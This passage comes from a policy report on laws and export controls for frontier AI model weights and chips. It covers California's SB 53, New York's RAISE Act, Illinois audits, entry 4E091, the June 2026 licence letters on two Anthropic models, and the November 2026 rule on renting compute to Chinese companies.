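This gives companies a reason to be vague, because more specific disclosures are more useful but carry more legal risk. Suppose one developer writes that two people must approve every copy of the weights, and another writes that it applies appropriate access controls. If an engineer at each company then copies the weights alone, the first company has broken the law, while the second can argue that its controls were appropriate.

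Some other provisions have the opposite effect. A developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore lawfully lower its security, but it must do so publicly. The law also protects certain employees who report violations to the state's Attorney General, which matters because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows its framework.

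### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature originally passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group preferred this approach because it gave the public some recourse if a company failed to protect them. It also wanted any federal law to let agencies set standards and enforce them.

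That version never took effect. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's, with the same thresholds and the same clause on unreleased weights. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

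New York's amended act still differs from California's SB 53 in ways that could matter for security. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the required topics, while the New York act requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A single sentence about appropriate access controls might satisfy SB 53 but probably would not satisfy the New York act.

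New York will also have an office, funded by the large developers, within its Department of Financial Services to administer the act. The office can make rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. For example, it could require companies to send it their frameworks. This power could remedy much of the vagueness, but it covers what companies disclose and does not obviously allow the office to set a minimum level of protection.

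### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois has added an outside check through Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), signed in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from that year large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contact details and report serious incidents. Its main security provisions start a year later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the duty to publish a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The law, officially the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same clause on weights as California's.

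From that date, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before its duty starts. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the framework section of the act, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. The process works as follows:

1. The developer chooses an auditor that has experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
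2. The auditor gets access to everything it reasonably needs, including the full text of any document that the developer published with redactions. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.
3. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. It also explains its methods and names the people involved.
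4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from asking companies to document their risk management towards making them show that it works as intended. Illinois is stricter on this point than the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for independent security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate.

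The audit measures a company mainly against its own promises. If a company's framework limited the data leaving a protected system to half the size of the weights each year, an auditor could confirm that the limit worked and pass the company. A thief could still take the whole file in two years, and RAND suggests a limit of under 1% a year for some systems at SL3. The auditor can recommend improvements if it finds a material deviation, but the act gives it no security level to apply.

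John Curran, the Illinois Senate's Republican leader, objected that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then added the rules on who may audit and on protecting confidential information. TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety.

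That objection is weaker for weight security than for many other parts of a framework. Whether a company logs who copied its weights is a matter of fact, while there is much more room for dispute over whether its tests adequately measured the risk of a biological attack. A more serious problem may be that the developer selects and pays the auditor, who could hesitate to report failures for fear of losing next year's contract. Financial auditing has the same problem, and the ban on fees that depend on the result only partly solves it.

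| Rule | Who must disclose | What it requires on weights | Who receives the information | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations (lower for biological models) | A report on ownership, possession and protection | Federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | A description of the approach to securing unreleased weights | The public, with redactions | In force since January 2026 |
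| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | A detailed description of how the developer secures unreleased weights | The public, with redactions | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly audit | The public, with redactions; the auditor sees everything relevant | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

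### Developers outside the three states

Most frontier developers, wherever they are based, will have to comply with these laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, interprets them as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois. New York's law explicitly covers models that operate even partly in the state. The firm adds that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies will grow more slowly, because one developer can have several such models and the revenue test excludes small firms.

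The United Kingdom does not require a company that trains a frontier model there to tell the public or any regulator how it protects the weights, though another country's law may. Google almost certainly meets both of California's tests, so the framework it must publish there should also cover models that Google DeepMind develops in London. British officials can read that framework, and AISI may learn more in private if the company cooperates.

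### What a published framework can reveal

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the Californian law. The document covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and includes the company's approach to protecting model weights. Anthropic was already publishing such material voluntarily. In May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections for its strongest model at the time, it said it had more than 100 security controls. They included a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Anthropic said the controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

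An outsider can tell from the announcement which attackers Anthropic had in mind and can compare its defences with those of other companies. But the announcement did not include figures for the data limit or the number of people with access. RAND's recommendations for SL3 depend partly on such figures, so nobody could use the announcement to check whether Anthropic met them.

A list of the security products a company uses, the places where it stores copies, or the activity its alarms miss would help an attacker. All three state laws therefore let developers redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years.

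Some of the most informative facts would help an attacker much less. For example, a company could publish its limit on outgoing data, since knowing the figure would not help a thief get the weights out any faster. It could also state which security level it aims for, whether outsiders have tested its defences in the past year, and roughly how many people can copy the weights. The last figure might help someone trying to bribe an employee, but giving a broad range would reduce that risk. None of the three laws specifically requires companies to disclose these facts.

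Confidential reports can be more detailed than public ones, and both Biden's order and the EU's Code of Practice use them. But the public has to trust the officials who read them, and a government office holding descriptions of every company's defences would be an attractive target for spies. Illinois partly avoids the second problem by letting auditors read sensitive material at the company.

Public frameworks are probably enough to expose a company that has neglected weight security altogether or admits to planning only for weak attackers, but they can't show whether a particular model is safe from theft. Someone independent has to see the details to judge that, so the Illinois audits could add more than a third state's framework would on its own.

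### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law, which is called preemption. President Trump's administration has sought such a law for AI since 2025, arguing that differing state rules burden companies and slow innovation. The first two attempts failed when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a preemption provision from the 2025 budget bill and congressional leaders left a similar proposal out of that year's defence bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

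According to the National Governors Association's summary, *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the White House then issued an executive order in December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and instructed officials to prepare proposals for Congress. The proposals followed on 20 March 2026. The law firm Proskauer reports that the administration wanted Congress to enact them by the end of the year.

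Two later drafts would have combined preemption with federal duties. One, released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state laws for three years. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording would probably suspend the duties on weights in all three states. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

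A Senate draft bill would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026). If that duty covered the theft of weights, it would require more than SB 53 does, because a company could breach it through poor security, not only by departing from its own description of that security.

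The complaint about a patchwork of state laws hardly applies to weight security, since all three states use the same clause on weights. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the states' definitions and requirements as nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI supports them as the basis of a de facto national standard. The audits are the main difference, and CNHI reports a complaint that Illinois had broken with a plan for the three states to follow one framework in the first year. The audits are also the weight-security measure most likely to be lost under a federal law, unless Congress included an equivalent.

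By late September the Senate negotiations had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections. Congress has not passed any of these proposals, so SB 53 remains in force and the New York and Illinois laws are still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

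## Export controls on model weights and on access to models

An export control requires a government licence before an item, software or technology goes to a foreign country or person. The United States has applied this power to AI models in two ways. In January 2025 it added the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models to its list of controlled technology, as entry 4E091. It never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. In June 2026 it issued an order, which lasted 18 days, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of its models.

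### Files, employees and remote users

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports to protect national security. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out most of this regulation by keeping the list of controlled items, issuing licences and investigating violations.

Sending a file abroad can be an export. If a Californian developer copied controlled weights to its own data centre in Dublin, it would be exporting them. Sending that copy on to Singapore would be a re-export, and giving it to another company in Ireland would be an in-country transfer. American rules can require a licence for each of these steps, including the two that take place outside the United States.

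If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). A company could therefore need a licence before an Indian employee in its San Francisco office opened a file of controlled weights.

Export controls are harder to apply to remote users, who never receive the model's weights. When a customer in London types a question, a data centre in Virginia may run the model and send back the answer, so only the question and the answer cross the Atlantic. Entry 4E091 did not cover this kind of access, but the order to Anthropic did.

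### Entry 4E091 (never enforced, removed in November 2026)

The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week and which dealt mostly with chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that whoever stole the weights could remove the model's safeguards more easily and copy the file anywhere in the world at once. The bureau therefore wanted to approve each place where a copy would be kept.

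A company that wanted to send weights abroad would have had to work through three questions:

1. **Does the entry cover the model?** It covered closed-weight models trained with 10^26 operations or more, including any fine-tuning. Published weights were exempt, and so were published weights that a company had trained a little further.
2. **Is the model better than the best open one?** The entry did not cover a closed model if it had taken less training than a developer would need to match the best published model.
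3. **Who will receive the weights?** Every destination required a licence, but there was an exception for companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 partners, including the UK, Japan and Taiwan. They could receive weights anywhere except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. For other companies, BIS would normally refuse.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and foreign developers had similar ones. The threshold was about twice the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, so the entry would not have affected any existing model when it was introduced.

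The second question resembles the exemption in the EU's Code of Practice, which also stops protecting closed models once a better open one exists. The Code compares the models' capabilities directly, while the American entry converted capability into a number of training operations, which a company can check against its own records. BIS left companies to estimate how much training it would take to match the best open model, using their judgement or advice from the government. After a release as strong as Kimi K3, the entry might have covered only a few of the most advanced models.

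To use the exception for partners, an exporter had to make sure that the recipient had taken certain security measures. Perkins Coie summarises these as baseline protection for chips and data, cybersecurity specific to AI, and standards for vetting and managing staff. Companies had until January 2026, a year after the rule was published, to put them in place. This was probably the closest the federal government has come to a general minimum standard for protecting weights, although it would have applied only to copies sent abroad.

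The entry also covered models trained outside the United States. Under what it calls a foreign direct product rule, BIS claimed jurisdiction over weights trained on chips made with American technology, which included nearly all advanced AI chips outside China. A London company that had trained a sufficiently powerful model on such chips would have needed the US government's permission to install it for a Brazilian bank, and would probably not have got it.

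The list of partners included ten EU member states, among them France, Germany and Ireland, but left out the other 17. A French company could have received controlled weights at a data centre in Poland, but BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to a request to send them to a Polish company.

BIS exempted employees of companies based in the United States or partner countries from the deemed export rule. It also imposed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. It aimed to control where the weights were kept while letting customers worldwide keep using the models.

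### Eighteen months of a valid but unenforced rule

Companies had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. But a press release cannot repeal a regulation, so 4E091 remained part of the regulations.

The formal repeal took another 18 months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) records that BIS sent a rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. BIS had planned to use that rule to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the entry was still in the regulations in mid-2026 and that BIS aimed to remove it by the end of September.

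The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the announcement at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded in May that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the blanket promise not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

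The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. A later administration could in theory have pursued a company for sending weights abroad without a licence in 2025, though it would have struggled to justify punishing a company that had relied on the government's announcement.

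The uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule mainly about chips, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and confirmed that BIS had never enforced it. Some of the Diffusion Rule's provisions on chips survive. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes, 4E091 does not, so the US control list no longer has an entry for model weights. General restrictions on dealing with certain foreign users, such as military intelligence services, may still apply to weights.

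### The Anthropic letters of June 2026

While the status of 4E091 was still unresolved, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one named company without the public notice that a general rule involves. BIS had already sent such letters to the chip designer Nvidia about sales to China.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter covering Anthropic's two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

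The government was concerned about customers misusing the models, not about theft. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Users could then have used the models to find unknown flaws in software and write working code to exploit them.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026).

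The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, in a second letter, it allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June, according to HSF Kramer, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began to restore access around the world.

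Some restrictions seem to have outlasted the order. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect information on users' citizenship and nationality. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reported that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with nationality checks, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations.

The order was much broader than the rule that the same administration had rejected as too burdensome:

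| Situation | Entry 4E091 (never enforced, removed November 2026) | Letter of 12 June 2026 (lifted 30 June) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights to a data centre in the UK | Allowed without a licence if the recipient qualified and met the security conditions | Licence needed if a foreign person would receive the model |
| Foreign employee in the United States | Exempt at companies from the US and partner countries | Licence needed; eased for Mythos 5 on 26 June |
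| Foreign customer using the model online | No new restriction | Licence needed |
| Models covered | Any closed model that met the technical tests | Two models from one company |

### Is access to a model an export?

According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 act that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

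Both grounds assume that there is a controllable item and that someone is exporting it, and Mayer Brown questions each assumption. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Missile blueprints, for example, are technology because someone needs them to build the missile. The letter did not identify any item whose development, production or use required Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The Diffusion Rule had at least named the weights as the controlled technology, whereas the letter appeared to treat the whole model as controlled technology.

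The department could reply that the model's output is what matters, because when a model writes working attack code for a foreign customer, something dangerous crosses the border even if the weights do not. Mayer Brown mentions a similar, narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS wanted to control offensive cyber capabilities rather than AI models in general. On that reading, a licence requirement for every use of the model is too broad, because it also covers foreign customers' harmless uses, such as getting help with a spreadsheet.

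The second assumption is harder to defend. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export as long as the user does not receive the software's source code or underlying technology. The cloud computing industry has relied on those opinions, and they were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown infers that lawmakers thought BIS did not yet have this power. The pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, since Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt, but BIS's own opinions are much stronger evidence.

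The letter's worldwide reach is also a problem, because the regulation on military intelligence is tied to particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about those countries' spies, but calls a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person "without precedent". Fear of Chinese or Russian intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off a hospital in Leeds, unless the department thought hostile users could easily pose as customers from friendly countries.

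BIS could have taken a more orderly approach by publishing a temporary entry on the control list that set out which technical features made a model too dangerous to export freely. Other developers would then have known whether their models were at risk, and Anthropic would not have been the only company affected. But drafting such an entry takes longer than writing a letter, and officials believed they were dealing with an emergency.

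### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not sue. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software and has developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported.

Legion argued that the order exceeded the powers granted by the Export Control Reform Act. It also said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

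The court never ruled, because Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored international access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

No court has therefore ruled on whether access to a model is an export, and the department could send another letter at any time. A company that received one would have to choose, as Anthropic did, between fighting in court for months with its best product switched off and negotiating, which might restore the product within weeks. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may bring faster and better results than a lawsuit. If other companies agree, the legal question could stay open for a long time.

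### The effect on British users

The UK would have been one of the most favoured destinations under 4E091, but the June letter put a British bank in the same position as a Chinese one. On its face, the letter made no exception for allied governments, so it would also have covered the AISI staff who test such models.

Lawyers and security companies in Britain saw the shutdown as a problem of dependence. Fiona Phillips, a partner at the law firm Marks & Clerk, told SC Media UK that export controls on goods such as chips generally set out restrictions in advance, so companies can plan their contracts around them. This control came with almost no notice. Chris Newton-Smith, chief executive of the compliance company IO, said many firms now use models from a few providers every day, and few of those firms had tested what would happen if they lost access.

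Mayur Upadhyaya, head of the software company APIContext, advised companies to think of AI models, like cloud providers, as outside services that could fail. He also doubted that restricting access by nationality could work well, because development teams, suppliers and customers are spread across many countries.

A British company can prepare by arranging a second supplier, but this helps less if both suppliers are American, because the same department can write to both. An open-weight model on the company's own servers would keep working, but it would be somewhat weaker and, in many cases, Chinese.

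### Rules in the UK, the EU and China

The UK publishes its controls as the UK Strategic Export Control Lists, and the EU has a common list in its dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821. Neither had an equivalent of 4E091 when the United States introduced it in January 2025. Both lists come largely from international agreements, especially the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members include Russia and decide by consensus. The UK and several EU countries have added some items, such as quantum computers, on their own, so they could add model weights without an international agreement.

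The British and EU systems can both control exports of model weights in some circumstances. They treat sending technology electronically as an export, and they have "catch-all" powers over items that are not on any control list. The authorities can inform an exporter that a particular item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in certain countries, and the exporter then needs a licence. This power is the closest British and European counterpart to an is-informed letter, but it depends on a suspected weapons or military use, so it would be difficult to apply to every foreign customer of a commercial chatbot. Neither system has a general rule that treats sharing technology with a foreign colleague inside the UK or the EU as an export.

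China's Export Control Law of 2020 is closer to the American approach. It covers technology and related data, and it applies when a Chinese person or company provides a controlled item to a foreigner, wherever the transfer takes place. In 2020 China also added some AI techniques, including personalised recommendation, to a separate catalogue of technologies whose export is restricted. This gave the government a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm. The additions covered know-how and did not specifically mention language model weights.

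In practice China seems more concerned about people than about model weights. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. Yet Moonshot AI was able to publish the weights of Kimi K3. A government that allows weights to be published has little reason to require an export licence for them, but it may still want to keep the engineers who know how to train the next model.

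### Do export controls prevent theft?

BIS presented 4E091 partly as a protection against theft. It argued that each copy of model weights sent abroad gives attackers another target, even if the recipient is a trustworthy company in an allied country.

An export control regulates companies that want to transfer weights lawfully. It does nothing to secure a server in Virginia, which a hacker can attack from anywhere in the world. Most of the routes that RAND lists, such as stolen credentials, bribed staff and compromised suppliers, work just as well against servers in the developer's own country. A developer that never sent its weights abroad could have complied fully with 4E091 while protecting them badly.

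The objection is right about the licence requirement but less so about the conditions attached to it. A company that wanted to use the exception for partners had to confirm that the recipient had proper security, which is in effect a duty to protect weights. For American models stored in British data centres, this would have added a security requirement that British law lacks. It disappeared with the rest of the entry in November, before BIS had ever applied it.

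The June letter had even less to do with theft. While the models were switched off, their weights presumably stayed on servers, as attractive to a thief as before. The licence requirement for foreign employees could have weakened security if it locked out engineers who maintained the company's defences. The letter could hinder only one form of copying, distillation, which depends on access to the model, and a determined distiller could probably have used accounts held by Americans.

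Export controls on weights and on access cannot restrict open-weight models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer has published the weights, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips.

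## Controls on AI chips and on remote use of them

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the factories that make them depend on American technology. The United States therefore claims the right to license the chips' export almost anywhere. It uses this power to decide who may buy chips, how some buyers must guard them, and now whose work the buyers may run on them. Its main instruments are an approval scheme for foreign data centres, agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and a November 2026 rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

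### Approved data centres

A supplier normally needs a licence to ship restricted chips. In October 2024 BIS opened another route, the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation. The operator of a foreign data centre applies for approval, after which suppliers can ship to it without individual licences. Each shipment must match the operator's entry on a published list, which gives the eligible items and the site's address, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024). An operator can't use approval of one site to receive chips at another.

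The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) describes the review of applicants as rigorous and based on "detailed and verifiable criteria". Applicants may have to give details of their customers, security measures and compliance procedures (Export Compliance Daily, 2024), and the host government must give assurances that the technology will be safe. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides on applications.

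The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule set out the security conditions more fully. It split the scheme into a universal status, for companies from the United States and its closest partners, and a national status. According to a BIS notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, the national status was open to data centre operators from anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, provided they owned their computing capacity. Applicants for either status needed a record of meeting "established physical, cyber, and personnel security standards" for large data centres, or a credible plan to meet them. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations from August 2026, also lists compliance with US export law and respect for human rights. Applicants also had to manage risks from their suppliers.

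The baseline security obligations were due to start on 15 January 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025). BIS probably removed them in November, when it rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. The 2024 scheme predates that rule and may well survive in its original form, which has less definite standards.

If an operator breaks the conditions, the committee can change its entry or remove it from the list, and suppliers then need a licence for each shipment again. Violating export law can also lead to fines of up to twice the transaction's value and, in criminal cases, to prison. Chips already delivered stay where they are, so the threat of removal works best on an operator that wants the next generation of chips.

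### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The US requires a licence to export advanced chips to a group of countries that includes both Gulf states, which gave it bargaining power when they asked for very large numbers of chips. In May 2025 President Trump and the UAE announced plans for a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. The UAE committed to aligning its national security rules more closely with American ones, including protections against the diversion of US technology.

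In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them.

The published statements do not show whether the conditions cover, for example, staff vetting, protection of model weights or inspections by American officials. G42's chief executive had said in 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware, which suggests that its suppliers were among the US government's concerns. Privately negotiated terms can be stricter than a general regulation and tailored to a particular site, but outsiders can't compare them with RAND's security levels or tell whether the parties comply.

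### How restricted chips reached Chinese users

A middleman can buy chips in one country and ship them on to China. The owner can also leave the chips in place and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet.

Documents show the first method in use. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. These numbers are small for an industry that sells chips by the hundred thousand, but C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly and considers its totals almost certainly too low.

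Governments in the region have also struggled to track the goods. Fortune (2025) covered a Singapore fraud case in which servers that probably contained Nvidia chips had gone to Malaysia. The Singaporean minister K. Shanmugam said it was uncertain whether they had stayed there.

The largest case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that C4ADS says imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. American officials suspect that it passed restricted chips to China or gave Chinese companies remote access to chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. Tom's Hardware reported that BIS inspected Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in late 2024, and that nobody had published definitive proof of the suspected conduct. Bloomberg later questioned why Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data centres seemed able to hold, while Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion,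 according to a second Tom's Hardware article.

If Megaspeed only rented out its chips, it may not have broken any American export rule. Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on remote use covered rented computing capacity as well as software, so a Chinese company could rent chips it was not allowed to buy.

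The government changed this in November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive stepped down in a scandal involving an associate from Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the new rule the first policy response to the scandal. The rule does not name Megaspeed (Bureaucracy Times, *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain*, 2026).

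### The rule of November 2026

The interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026 without the usual prior comment period. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will accept public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still amend the rule. Unusually, the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

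Its main provision covers rented compute. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under embargo, including China. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the licence requirement by not asking who will use the chips.

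"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which score about 36,000 each.

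Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rule therefore applies to customers with far less computing power than frontier developers.

Other details make it harder to avoid:

- **Linked sites.** The total covers data centres that are networked to work as one, according to Morrison Foerster, so an owner can't stay under the limit by splitting a single cluster between two buildings.
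- **Later changes.** If a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point.
- **Mixed equipment.** American rules often ignore a foreign product with only a small share of American parts. This one does not.
- **Existing customers.** A data centre that was already providing this much compute has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

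BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat.

The second main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes these five countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Exports to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

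Under the two provisions, as BIS summarises them, the checks are on customers and their owners. Neither provision requires a data centre to guard its servers or vet its staff, so the rule deals with the misuse of compute rather than the theft of weights.

### A Malaysian data centre, before and after

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre in Johor and rents 2,000 H100s to the local subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. The chips' combined score is 2,000 × 15,800, or 31.6 million, which is well over the threshold.

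| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Malaysian owner buys new chips | BIS enforced no licence requirement specific to Malaysia | Licence needed |
| The Chinese subsidiary buys chips itself | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| The subsidiary rents 2,000 chips from the owner | Normally no licence | Licence needed |
| The subsidiary rents 500 chips from the owner | Normally no licence | The rental is below the threshold |
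| An American cloud company brings chips to its own site in Johor | No licence | No licence if the exporter reports and the site does not rent significant compute to such customers |

The requirement in the second row was already law because it depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where it was located. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains that the requirement dated from November 2023 and came into doubt when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. BIS confirmed in June 2026 that the requirement still applied worldwide. The subsidiary needed permission to buy 2,000 chips but not to rent them, and renting is much the same as buying for training a model.

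The freedom to rent AI chips had one exception. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that a data centre operator might need a licence if it knew its customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An operator can usually find out who owns its customer, but it would seldom know that the customer planned to train such models.

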